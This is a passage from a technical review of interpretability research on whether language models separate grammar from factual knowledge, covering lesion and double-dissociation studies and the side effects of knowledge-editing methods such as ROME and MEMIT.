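### Why agreement can share units when circuits don't overlap

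Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that different kinds of agreement share units. This may seem to conflict with the low overlap among formal circuits, partly because the two studies report overlap differently. The sets of agreement units shared 15% to 23% of their members. For sets of equal size, that is an IoU of about 0.08 to 0.13, no higher than the median of 0.15 among formal circuits.

The studies also compared different tasks. Kryvosheieva and colleagues' figure covers only kinds of agreement, while Hanna and colleagues' formal group also includes the choice between "never" and "ever" and the meaning of "roses". The median for this mixed group could be low even if its agreement tasks share more with one another.

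Most importantly, the methods identify different objects. Kryvosheieva and colleagues' units are coordinates of the residual stream, while an edge is a connection between two particular components. Suppose one head raises coordinate 500 after a plural subject and another head raises it after "these". The two tasks then share a unit but use different edges. Two tasks can also share an edge but use different units, if the edge carries grammatical number in some coordinates and a country's identity in others.

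The measurements also come from different moments. The unit search recorded activity at the end of the sentence, while the circuit search looks for edges that affect the next word before the model produces it. A model could have shared units that respond to agreement errors even if it uses partly different circuits to choose the right form.

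## Can grammar be disabled while knowledge survives, and the reverse?

Two circuits that share few edges may still depend on the same few important ones, so low overlap doesn't guarantee that grammar would survive damage to factual recall. The direct test is to break one ability and check the other. Neurologists have this kind of evidence from people with aphasia and semantic dementia, and researchers can get it from a model by damaging it deliberately.

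### Two lesions, equally severe

Suppose a lesion lowers a model's accuracy on agreement from 90% to 60%, and its accuracy on capital cities from 90% to 85%. Agreement may depend more on the damaged part, or it may just be more fragile, so that any damage would affect it first. A second lesion that harms capitals more than agreement would rule out the fragility explanation, and the two results together are called a double dissociation.

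The two lesions must also do about the same total damage. Suppose agreement and recall depend on exactly the same parts, but as damage increases, agreement declines steadily while recall stays intact at first and then drops sharply. A mild lesion might lower agreement by 10 points and leave recall unchanged, and a severe one might lower agreement by 30 points and recall by 60. This looks like a double dissociation, although only the amount of damage has changed. If both abilities share one mechanism, equally severe lesions should produce the same pattern of losses.

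Kryvosheieva and colleagues ablated agreement units but tested only grammar, so their results can't supply even the first half of a double dissociation.

### Clamping one side of a neuron's range

Kong and colleagues come closest to a full test, using Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. These models have gated MLPs like Gemma's, in which each neuron multiplies two terms. One term first passes through a smooth function called SiLU, and its value before that step is the pre-activation. Older models often used a function that turned every negative pre-activation into zero. SiLU turns negative pre-activations into small negative numbers, so the negative range can carry information. For example, if two similar words give a neuron pre-activations of -1 and -5, SiLU converts them to about -0.27 and -0.03. Kong and colleagues erased such differences by setting negative pre-activations to zero,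 and they left positive ones unchanged.

They did this to the 1% of neurons in each layer whose pre-activations were distributed least like a bell curve, about 143 per layer in Llama. They chose these neurons without using a grammar test, which makes the result more convincing than if they had picked neurons for their effect on a grammar benchmark. They rescaled each neuron's values before measuring the distribution, so that they wouldn't select neurons just for having large values.

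As a control, they clamped the neurons whose distributions were closest to a bell curve, adding more until perplexity on Wikipedia text rose as much as it had under the first lesion. This took 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen, far more than in the first lesion.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points. TSE (Targeted Syntactic Evaluation) is a set of about 350,000 minimal pairs that test subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns and words such as "ever". The last column averages eight benchmarks that don't test grammar.

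| Model | Neurons clamped | BLiMP | TSE | Eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | selected 1% | -3.7 | -29.2 | -3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | control 40% | +0.3 | +1.5 | -10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | selected 1% | -5.4 | -30.0 | -1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | control 50% | -0.5 | +2.6 | -8.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | selected 1% | -1.9 | -6.2 | -2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | control 20% | -1.2 | -2.4 | -1.7 |

Llama and Mistral show a clear double dissociation. Their accuracy on TSE fell to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy on BLiMP fell much less, although the abstract describes a sharp drop on both. BLiMP covers many more phenomena, and when Kong and colleagues lesioned Llama a few layers at a time, this mostly damaged subject-verb agreement and ellipsis (leaving out words that the context supplies). The early layers were the most sensitive.

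Qwen doesn't show a double dissociation. Both lesions lowered its scores on the other benchmarks by about two points, and lesioning the selected neurons harmed grammar only slightly more than the control did.

The eight benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of school science, common sense, reading comprehension and resistance to popular misconceptions, rather than of factual recall. ARC Easy, a set of science questions, is probably among the closest to a test of knowledge. Llama lost 4.9 points on it when Kong and colleagues clamped the selected neurons and 20.7 points under the control. Mistral lost 1.2 and 13.0 points. Qwen lost more with the selected neurons clamped (4.5 points) than under the control (2.0 points). These losses may not be losses of knowledge, because a model can also fail a science question by misunderstanding it.

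Using perplexity to measure overall damage also affects the result. Clamping the selected neurons made Llama worse at predicting determiners, auxiliaries, particles and punctuation than clamping the control neurons did, but not worse at predicting nouns, verbs or adjectives. When two lesions raise perplexity equally, the one that does more harm to function words must do less harm to some other words. If Kong and colleagues had matched the lesions on how well the model predicted nouns, they would probably have clamped fewer control neurons, and the control would have lowered scores on the other benchmarks by less. Clamping the selected neurons would still have damaged TSE performance far more, so the grammar half of the result is more secure.

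These neurons don't only handle grammar, either. Removing their positive values raised Llama's perplexity more than removing their negative ones. In the smaller Pythia 1.4B, one such neuron separates "for" from "the", but another mostly separates numbers from other words.

### Removing chosen facts from GPT-2

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, tried the reverse, which was to remove facts and keep language. They gave every weight in the upper half of GPT-2's layers an on/off switch, then trained the switches towards four goals:

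- The model should lose its preference for the right answer on a small set of target facts.
- Its predictions for other facts should stay the same.
- Its predictions for Wikipedia text should stay the same.
- As few weights as possible should be off.

Seven of the ten sets of target facts came from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Each of these seven held 11 to 19 facts of the form "A house is a building". The table gives GPT-2 Small's average perplexity on these sets. The perplexity of a fact depends only on the probability of its last word.

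| Condition | Target facts | Other facts | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| Chosen weights off (1.4%) | +590.9 | -0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights off (1.4%) | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Chosen neurons off (4.7%) | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |

When the switches acted on single weights, the model lost the target facts and almost nothing else, but when they acted on whole neurons, it also got worse at recalling the other facts. This suggests that different facts share neurons but can be separated at the level of weights, so here too the answer depends on how small the parts are.

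The first row of changes makes the separation look stronger than it is. Bayazit and colleagues trained the switches to leave other facts and ordinary text unaffected, so the experiment shows that such a set of weights exists, but not that the model stores those facts separately. The set is 1.4% of the roughly 42 million weights in the layers they searched in GPT-2 Small, or about 600,000 weights for fewer than 20 facts. With so many switches, training might find a combination that interferes with the target facts without removing whatever stored them.

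GPT-2 Small was also poor at predicting these facts. Its perplexity of 162 means it gave the right word a typical probability of about 0.6%. The method did work on larger versions of GPT-2, raising perplexity on the target facts by 253% to 5,589%.

Bayazit and colleagues didn't test grammar separately. A rise of 0.5 in perplexity makes a general collapse of language very unlikely, but grammatical agreement could still have worsened in some sentences. They searched only the upper layers because earlier research had found basic linguistic features in the lower ones. Kong and colleagues' lesions in Llama also did the most harm to grammar when they were in the early layers. Language may therefore have survived partly because Bayazit and colleagues didn't search the layers it depends on most.

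The "is a" facts are also hard to classify, because they closely resemble the category-word task ("Roses are a type of flower"), which Hanna and colleagues counted as part of formal competence. By that classification, the WordNet experiments removed word meanings and kept the rest of language. The other three sets, which held slightly more than half of the facts, came from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense knowledge. They covered a wider range of relations about fruit, the sun and swimming.

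### Three neurons that every task needs

Some lesions destroy both abilities at once. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would wreck the model. They added random noise to a passage's embeddings, ranked neurons by how much their values changed, and set them to zero in that order until perplexity rose at least tenfold. The neurons they found were mostly in the output of $W_{down}$, the last step of an MLP, whereas "MLP neurons" usually means the intermediate values.

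In a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek built on Llama, three neurons were enough. Qin and colleagues asked it for the capital of France and masked them one at a time:

| Neurons masked | Probability of "Paris" | Rank of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.738 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.457 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.000005 | 30,698 |

Masking all three neurons raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.9 to about 22,000. Its scores on seven benchmarks fell to zero, including SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions on which it had scored 31%. Masking only three neurons was also enough in Gemma-7B, where perplexity rose by more than 20 orders of magnitude. Other models were more robust. In Qwen2.5-32B, it took 45 neurons, and perplexity rose only from 7.4 to 101.

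The neurons in a set can compensate for the loss of others in the set. In Llama-3.2-1B, masking any three of the four critical neurons raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 24.9, but masking all four raised it to about 1.6 million.

This is good evidence that writing fluent text and recalling "Paris" depend on some of the same components. But the model also lost mathematics and programming, so it isn't evidence that those components do anything specific to grammar or facts. Similarly, a computer's spreadsheet and music player both need its power supply, but that doesn't show that they share code.

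The zeros themselves probably did much of the harm. The damaged model's perplexity of 1.6 million is far worse than the 128,000 it would get by guessing evenly among Llama-3.2-1B's roughly 128,000 tokens. Losing information makes a model less certain, but it shouldn't make it confidently wrong. The masked model was probably in a state that never occurs in normal use, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

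Qin and colleagues argue that their critical neurons aren't simply outliers with extreme values, because masking them had the same effect in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic. That test rules out rounding errors but not outliers, since a coordinate with a value of 8,000 would be an outlier at any precision.

### Units chosen because they respond to language

Outliers are also the main problem with the units that AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) selected in *The LLM language network*. They selected the units by comparing sentences with lists of non-words, as neuroscientists do to find a person's language areas. These units predicted human brain activity better than random units did. According to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), switching them off significantly impaired performance on linguistic tasks.

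Hanna and colleagues object that this search tends to pick outlier units, whose values can be up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. Even storing those values less precisely can severely harm a model's performance, so setting them to zero could damage much more than language. The lesion might have removed a few units that every task needs, like those Qin and colleagues found.

The objection doesn't prove that the units were outliers. To settle the matter, researchers could replace the units' values with their averages instead of zero, and compare them with units that have equally large values but don't distinguish sentences from non-words. They would also have to test abilities other than language. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a "core linguistic region" of weights whose removal harmed a model in many languages, but Hanna and colleagues criticise them for not checking whether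 the model's other abilities survived.

### Neurons for parts of speech

*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* looks for neurons tied to the kind of word that comes next. The researchers took sentence beginnings from the British National Corpus that were reliably followed by a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. They found the MLP neurons in Llama-3-8B that contributed most to each prediction and kept those whose contribution depended significantly on the word's category. This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total.

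They then switched these neurons off and counted how often the predicted word changed category.

| Original prediction | Random neurons off | Selected neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 4.1% | 59.2% |
| Verb | 4.5% | 46.3% |
| Adverb | 0.9% | 37.0% |
| Noun | 4.9% | 22.3% |

The difference is large, but the random control is too weak to show that these neurons specialise in grammar. The researchers selected neurons that strongly influence the output, and most random neurons have little influence. A fairer control would use neurons that influence the output just as much but respond equally to all four categories. It would also need to match the rise in perplexity, as Kong and colleagues did.

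A change of category isn't always a grammatical error, since both "hot" and "served" can follow "The soup was". The study also included no factual prompts, so it can't show whether Llama would still have named a country's capital correctly with these neurons turned off.

### Lesions modelled on aphasia

In two studies from 2026, researchers tried to give models specific language disorders. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and in broken grammar but understand fairly well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. If researchers could produce each disorder separately in a model, that would be evidence that its grammar and its command of meaning depend on different parts.

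Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, compared OLMo, an ordinary transformer, with OLMoE, a related mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in OLMoE consists of 64 smaller networks, and a router selects eight of them for each token. The researchers trained copies of both models on transcripts from patients with each disorder and ranked the units by how much they contributed to that training. They then went back to the original models and replaced the weights of the top 0.5% to 2% of units with random values.

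The models were scored on a text version of a clinical test of speech, comprehension, repetition and naming. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a patient below 93.8 counts as having aphasia. The intact models scored 94 to 95, barely above that cutoff. Lesions to the selected units lowered the score more than random lesions of the same size. But in OLMo, the Broca and Wernicke lesions were about equally harmful, and the two sets of units had similar importance for the phenomena in BLiMP. The sets were more distinct in OLMoE. Ordinary transformers may therefore separate these functions less than mixture-of-experts models do, although a comparison of two models can't establish that. The clinical test includes naming but not recall of facts about the world.

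*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) covers 11 models, from GPT-2 XL to Qwen3.5-9B, and includes a test of factual knowledge. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people retelling Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich. It learned to distinguish healthy speech, several types of aphasia and the garbage that only a broken model produces. They then zeroed attention heads one by one until the classifier classified the model's own story as showing the target disorder, and restored any heads that didn't need to be zeroed to get that result.

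This worked in 54 of 66 attempts. With 101 heads off, Llama-2-13B could no longer tell the Cinderella story in sentences, but it still answered "yes" when asked whether it knew the story. That sounds like grammar failing while knowledge survives, but the other measurements don't support such a clean split:

- The Broca and Wernicke lesions for the same model and story shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion. Across all pairs, they shared three times as many heads as expected by chance.
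- On other prompts, the lesions produced their target disorder in only 1 of 184 answers. They still damaged the models' language, but not in the intended way.
- On multiple-choice questions about global facts and world history, the log-probability of the right answer fell by a median of 0.89. Its probability was therefore only about 41% of what it had been ($e^{-0.89} \approx 0.41$).

Performance on factual questions fell by widely varying amounts. The median fall was 1.59 in the Llama-2 models but 0.11 in the Pythia models, which are weak enough that they may have been mostly guessing before the lesion. The study didn't test whether equally damaging lesions elsewhere would cause similar falls, so the heads may have no special connection with facts.

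The researchers got a cleaner separation when they left all the heads on and added a direction to the residual stream. Each direction was the model's average state on patients' transcripts minus its average state on healthy people's. On new prompts, at least one of two human experts recognised Broca's aphasia in 44 of 76 answers with the Broca direction and in 13 of 77 with the Wernicke direction. For Wernicke's aphasia, the counts were 9 of 76 and 44 of 77. This is a double dissociation between two kinds of language failure, but the researchers didn't test factual knowledge with these directions.

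However, Roll and colleagues (2026), whose work the study discusses, concluded that the errors of damaged models don't really resemble those of people with aphasia.

### Removing syntax or meaning from a sentence

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) examines whether the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 keeps a sentence's structure separate from its meaning in its internal representation. The study did not change the model's output.

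To isolate structure, they averaged the representations of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". The meanings differ, so they should mostly cancel out. To isolate meaning, they averaged translations of one sentence into six languages. They call these averages centroids. They then removed a centroid $S$ from a sentence's representation $X$ by subtracting the part of $X$ that points in the same direction:

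$$X' = X - \frac{X \cdot S}{|S|^2}\, S$$

For example, if $X$ is (3, 4) and $S$ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Two tests measured what remained. In one, a simple classifier had to identify the sentence's sequence of parts of speech. In the other, the researchers checked whether the sentence's paraphrase was among the three most similar of about 2,000 candidates.

| Removed | Structure identified | Paraphrase found |
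|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Its own syntactic centroid | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Its own semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Another sentence's syntactic centroid | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Another sentence's semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.83 |

This is a clean double dissociation, and random centroids had little effect. Removing structure helped slightly with paraphrases, probably because paraphrases often differ in structure ("The rules must be followed with care" for "We must carefully observe the rules").

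But each score comes from the best-performing layer. Meaning is only weakly present in the early layers, so a classifier could do well there even if removing meaning had damaged the structure in later layers. Acevedo and colleagues also compared sentences layer by layer. Removing meaning barely affected the similarity between sentences with the same structure, which supports the table. However, removing structure made paraphrases less similar, especially in the middle layers, and this does not support the table. They concluded that structure is largely independent of meaning, but meaning is only partly separable from structure.

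Understanding a sentence is also different from recalling a fact. Matching "We must carefully observe the rules" to its paraphrase requires no knowledge of the world beyond what the words mean. Acevedo and colleagues didn't intervene while the model was generating text, so their experiment also doesn't show whether the model would have made agreement errors.

### Grammar and facts in the same test

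Few of these studies measured both abilities.

| Study | Test of grammar | Test of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | BLiMP and TSE | science questions among eight benchmarks |
| Bayazit and colleagues | perplexity only | target facts and other facts |
| Qin and colleagues | perplexity only | SimpleQA and the capital of France |
| *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* | category of the next word | none |
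| Wang and colleagues | clinical language test | none |
| *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* | signs of aphasia in the model's writing | questions on global facts and history |
| Acevedo and colleagues | sequence of parts of speech | none |

The two studies that tested grammar and knowledge separately got different results. Kong and colleagues' lesion reduced Llama to near chance on the TSE grammar test but lowered its score on easy science questions by only about five points. The aphasia-style lesions made the models' writing incoherent and the right answers to factual questions much less likely.

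The results may differ because the experiments damaged different parts of the models. Kong and colleagues altered MLP neurons, while the aphasia-style lesions removed attention heads. Grammatical agreement and factual recall both need attention, so removing heads could easily harm both, while the MLP neurons that promote "are" or "Paris" could be more specialised. That would fit Li and Subramani's ablations, in which neurons separated the tasks much better than heads or layers did.

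None of these experiments compared the effects of two equally damaging lesions on both agreement and direct recall, with prompts such as the keys and France ones. Kong and colleagues' two lesions would be a good place to start, because the only new step would be to test the damaged models on prompts about capitals and birthplaces.

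## Why does an edit to one fact affect anything else?

An edit to a fact is meant to change only one answer, but the weights it changes aren't reserved for that fact. ROME, the editing method that Hase et al. and Niu et al. tested, rewrites $W_{down}$ in one MLP layer. The model multiplies that layer's neuron values by this matrix at every token of every text. An edit about France therefore also changes the computation for "The keys on the cabinet", and we can calculate by how much.

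### The ROME update

Meng and colleagues treat the whole of $W_{down}$, here $W$ for short, as a memory that turns keys into values. In Geva and colleagues' account each neuron has its own key, but here a key $k$ is the full list of neuron values at one token, and its value is the MLP's output, $Wk$. An edit has three steps:

1. Find the subject's key, $k_*$. The model generates 50 short random texts, the researchers put the subject's name after each one, and they average the neuron values at the name's last token.
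2. Find a new value, $v_*$. Gradient descent searches for an MLP output at that token that makes the model give the new answer. A second goal is to keep the predictions after a phrase like "France is a" unchanged, so that the model still treats France as a country.
3. Change the weights so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$.

Many changes $\Delta$ to the weights would achieve the third step. ROME uses the one that disturbs typical keys least. If $k_1, \dots, k_n$ are keys from ordinary text, the problem is to minimise

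$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \Delta k_i \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta k_* = v_* - Wk_*$$

Let $C = \sum_i k_i k_i^\top$, the key covariance matrix, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives $\Delta C = \Lambda k_*^\top$ for some vector $\Lambda$, so $\Delta = \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top$. The constraint then determines $\Lambda$:

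$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

This update is a rank-one matrix, a column times a row, so for any input it can only add a multiple of the edit vector $v_* - Wk_*$. The multiple depends on the covariance $C$, which is large in directions that many keys share. Its inverse is small in those directions, so the update depends mostly on what is unusual about the subject's key.

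Meng and colleagues derived the same formula by assuming that training had made $W$ the best least-squares fit to the model's existing keys and values. The derivation above doesn't need that assumption.

### Many edits over several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to insert thousands at once. It doesn't force every new fact to come out exactly. It minimises the total error on old and new keys together, which gives

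$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the edited subjects, and the columns of $R$ are the changes in output required for those keys. $C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a weight, typically 15,000. A larger weight better preserves the outputs for old keys. For a single edit, this formula gives the ROME update scaled down, slightly or greatly depending on the weight.

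MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds the state at the end of layer 8 that would produce each new answer. Layer 3 then gets an update meant to supply a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Since each update alters the input to the layers above, MEMIT recomputes the keys before moving up. Spreading the change keeps each layer's update small, but an edit then alters six matrices instead of one.

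### How much of an edit another input receives

Multiplying the ROME update by some other key $k$ gives the side effect on that input:

$$\Delta k = p\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad p = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The edit shifts the MLP's output for each input by the edit vector times $p$. Here $p$ is the covariance-weighted overlap between the input's key and the edited subject's key, divided by the edited key's overlap with itself. The edited subject has $p = 1$ and gets the full edit. The output doesn't change for an input with $p = 0$, and it shifts in the opposite direction for an input with negative $p$.

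Suppose $C$ is the two-dimensional identity matrix and we make an edit at the key (1, 0). An input with the key (0.3, 0.95) has an overlap of 0.3 with the edited key. The edited key's overlap with itself is 1, so the input receives 30% of the edit. If the edit vector is (0, 2), the output for this input shifts by (0, 0.6), even if the input has nothing to do with the edited fact.

The covariance $C$ matters when some directions are more common than others. If $C$ is the identity matrix, an edit at the key (1, 1) applies at half strength to inputs with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). If typical keys vary more along the first axis, so that $C$ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, the first input receives 10% of the edit and the second 90%. ROME therefore changes the outputs for common kinds of input less, partly by changing the outputs for rare kinds more.

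### Superposition

An edit would have no side effects if every pair of keys had zero overlap, but a model doesn't have enough dimensions for that. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these to represent more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. This is called superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks.

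In one experiment, a network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features stored in overlapping directions interfere with each other, because one active feature looks like weak activity in the others. This does little harm if the features are rarely active together.

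An edit to one feature would also affect the features that overlap with it whenever they are active. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31. If all five features are equally common, an edit to one passes 31% of its effect to each neighbour and 81%, in the opposite direction, to each of the other two.

*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) derives the formula for $p$ and reports its value for every pair among 128 subjects in 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-13B. Every layer of every model had overlaps, most of them close to zero and a few large. Within a model family, the overlaps were more concentrated near zero in larger models, so an edit to a larger model should leak less.

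Hu and colleagues found that the writers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky had a $p$ of 1.00 in the first layer of GPT-J. They predicted that editing that layer to change one man's native language to French would also change the other's to French. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had a $p$ of 1.00. Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs are closely related pieces of knowledge.

A simpler explanation is that the names in each pair end in the same token. Attention and the MLP run in parallel in GPT-J, so the first MLP receives only the current token's embedding, and any two names with the same last token have identical keys in that MLP. MEMIT edits GPT-J from layer 3 upwards, where earlier attention layers may already have distinguished the two names.

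For a series of edits, the side effects add up:

$$\text{total shift for input } j = \sum_{i} p_{ij}\,\delta_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is the vector for edit $i$. Hu and colleagues argue that this interference grows in proportion to the number of edits and is the fundamental reason why long series fail. But the overlaps they measured average about zero, so many shifts should cancel. With 10,000 edits of equal size and an overlap of 0.01 each, the total is 100 times the size of one edit if every shift points the same way, but only about 1 if the directions are random. Proportional growth is therefore closer to the worst case.

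### What overlap means for agreement

For an edit to change the verb after "The keys on the cabinet", it has to change the model's preference for "are" over "is". If the shift is small, the effect of an edit with vector $\delta$ at one token is roughly

$$\text{change in preference} \approx p\,(g \cdot \delta)$$

where $g$ is the sensitivity of that preference to the MLP's output at that token. Agreement is safe if its keys don't overlap with the edited one, and also if the edit vector points in a direction that doesn't affect the choice of verb. An edit that promotes "Rome" has no obvious reason to favour singular or plural verbs.

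For example, if $p$ is 0.02 and $g \cdot \delta$ is 0.5, the preference changes by 0.01 logits, which is negligible. Sentences about the edited subject are at greater risk because their keys can have a $p$ near 1. Agreement in other sentences may be less affected, since the Wikipedia text used to estimate $C$ contains agreement in nearly every sentence. This is only an inference, because Hu and colleagues compared subjects of facts with one another and not with agreement sentences. Extending their measurement to agreement would require no new edits, only the key vectors from prompts such as the one about keys.

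An edit can also harm agreement by being too large. If the vector in the example were 100 times as long, the same overlap would change the preference by a whole logit, which would change the odds of "are" by a factor of 2.7. A large edit can do harm even in a direction unrelated to verbs, because each layer rescales the residual stream before using it. If the stream has length 10 and an edit adds a perpendicular vector of length 100, rescaling leaves everything that was in the stream before, including the subject's number, only about a tenth as strong.

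### Inconsistent keys in ROME

A single ROME edit sometimes ruined a model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, traced this to an inconsistency in ROME's official code. The formula uses the averaged key $k_*$ throughout, but in some places the code used the key of the bare subject, with no random text before it. The formula divides by the covariance-weighted overlap of $k_*$ with itself, which is always positive. The code divided by the overlap between two different keys, which can be almost zero, and this made some updates enormous.

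The table compares edits that ruined each model with normal ones. The perplexities are the highest Yang and colleagues found after any ruinous edit.

| Model | Denominator: normal edits | Denominator: ruinous edits | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Perplexity with consistent keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 68.8 | 26,085 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 49.0 | 25,909 | 51.8 |
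| Llama-2-7B | 2.63 | 0.01 | 33.2 | 10,575 | 33.2 |

If the denominator is 240 times too small, as the GPT-2 XL averages suggest, an input that should receive 0.5% of the edit receives 120% of it. With an error that large, almost any text has enough overlap for the edit to damage the model's output on it.

In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the ruinous edits had a one-token subject at the very start of the prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, and its neuron values are very different from those of later tokens. The bare key was therefore unlike the averaged key, which came from subjects with text before them. Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral avoid this because their tokenizers put a special marker first, and they collapsed in the same way when Yang and colleagues removed it. Llama-2 also had 21 ruinous edits whose subjects all ended in a full stop, and Yang and colleagues couldn't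 explain these.

Consistent keys prevented the collapse, but the GPT-2 XL edits that had caused it now worked only 5% of the time, because the test prompts still began with the bare subject. Adding random text before the prompts raised the success rate to 100%. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) independently identified the same inconsistency and found that consistent keys made the problematic updates orders of magnitude smaller.

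### Growing weights

Fixing the keys doesn't stop damage from building up over thousands of edits. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, all in layers 4 to 8. The norm of the edited matrices (the square root of the sum of their squared entries) grew more than tenfold under MEMIT and doubled under AlphaEdit, a later method that restricts the update to protect existing knowledge.

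Larger matrices produce larger outputs. Gupta and colleagues added up the average norms of the outputs that the model's attention heads and MLPs add to the residual stream. Layer 8's MLP accounted for 1% of the total before editing, 7% after AlphaEdit and almost 40% after MEMIT. Under MEMIT, the five edited layers together made up 85%. Outputs from the unedited layers, including those that carry grammatical number, were therefore a much smaller part of what later layers received.

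Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking" and argue that edits succeed partly because the edited layers override the others. But growth alone doesn't show that. If an update is unrelated to the existing weights, it is nearly perpendicular to them, and then the squared norms add:

$$\lVert W + \Delta \rVert^2 \approx \lVert W \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

Norms would therefore tend to rise with every edit, even if larger norms did not help the edit succeed. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports rising norms in GPT-2 XL under all four editing methods tested.

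To test whether the growth causes the damage, Gupta and colleagues added a penalty on the distance between the edited and original weights. The models then kept their general abilities for much longer. This is good evidence that the total amount of change matters, but the penalty also limits the side effects of overlapping keys, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the norm. In Llama-3-8B, the penalty worked best when they also stopped optimising each new value early. Without early stopping, MEMIT gave edited facts an average probability of 0.77, compared with 0.49 for facts the original model knew.

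In November 2026, Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), calculated how fast the norm can grow under different kinds of editor:

- If the editor ignores earlier edits, the upper limit rises in proportion to their number.
- If it tries not to disturb the keys of earlier edits, the limit rises with the logarithm of their number.
- If each step gives the same weights as making all the edits at once in the original model, the limit is constant.

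The third kind is Liu and colleagues' own method. After 10,000 edits, the logarithmic limit allows about ten times as much growth as the constant one. These limits assume that the keys and the required changes stay bounded, but that assumption can fail once the model starts to break down. In one run with the second kind of editor, the norm shot up after about 6,000 edits, and accuracy at classifying sentiment fell sharply at the same time.

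The third kind was much more stable in Qwen3-8B. Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, the norm in layer 4 rose from 170 to 212, and the norms in the other four edited layers rose by at most 12%. Accuracy on CoLA, a test of telling acceptable English sentences from unacceptable ones, was 71.5% after 1,000 edits and 72.0% after 10,000. At least by this measure, thousands of edits to facts don't necessarily damage a model's grammar.

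Norm growth may also be partly a symptom. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of general abilities to interference with the dominant singular directions of the weight matrices, the directions in which a matrix acts most strongly. When the researchers protected those directions in GPT-J, the norm also grew much less over 10,000 edits.

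### Representation shattering

Edits could also do harm by disrupting how a model arranges its representations of related things. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, represents the months roughly as a ring. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) studied what edits do to such a structure by training a two-layer transformer on an invented world.

The world had 2,048 entities in three separate circular orders. Its facts stated which entity was one to four steps away from another, clockwise or anticlockwise. The trained model answered more than 93% of these questions correctly, and its internal representations formed rings. The researchers then used ROME to give an entity a false neighbour. With $D_\varnothing$ and $D_*$ as the tables of distances between all entities' representations before and after the edit, they measured the distortion as

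$$R(D_*) = \frac{\lVert D_* - D_\varnothing \rVert_F}{\lVert D_\varnothing \rVert_F}$$

The table shows the average results for facts in a circular order that were not supposed to change with the edit. The first column is the number of steps between the true neighbour and the false one.

| Steps | Distortion | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | -1.9 |
| 2 | 20.84 | -66.7 |
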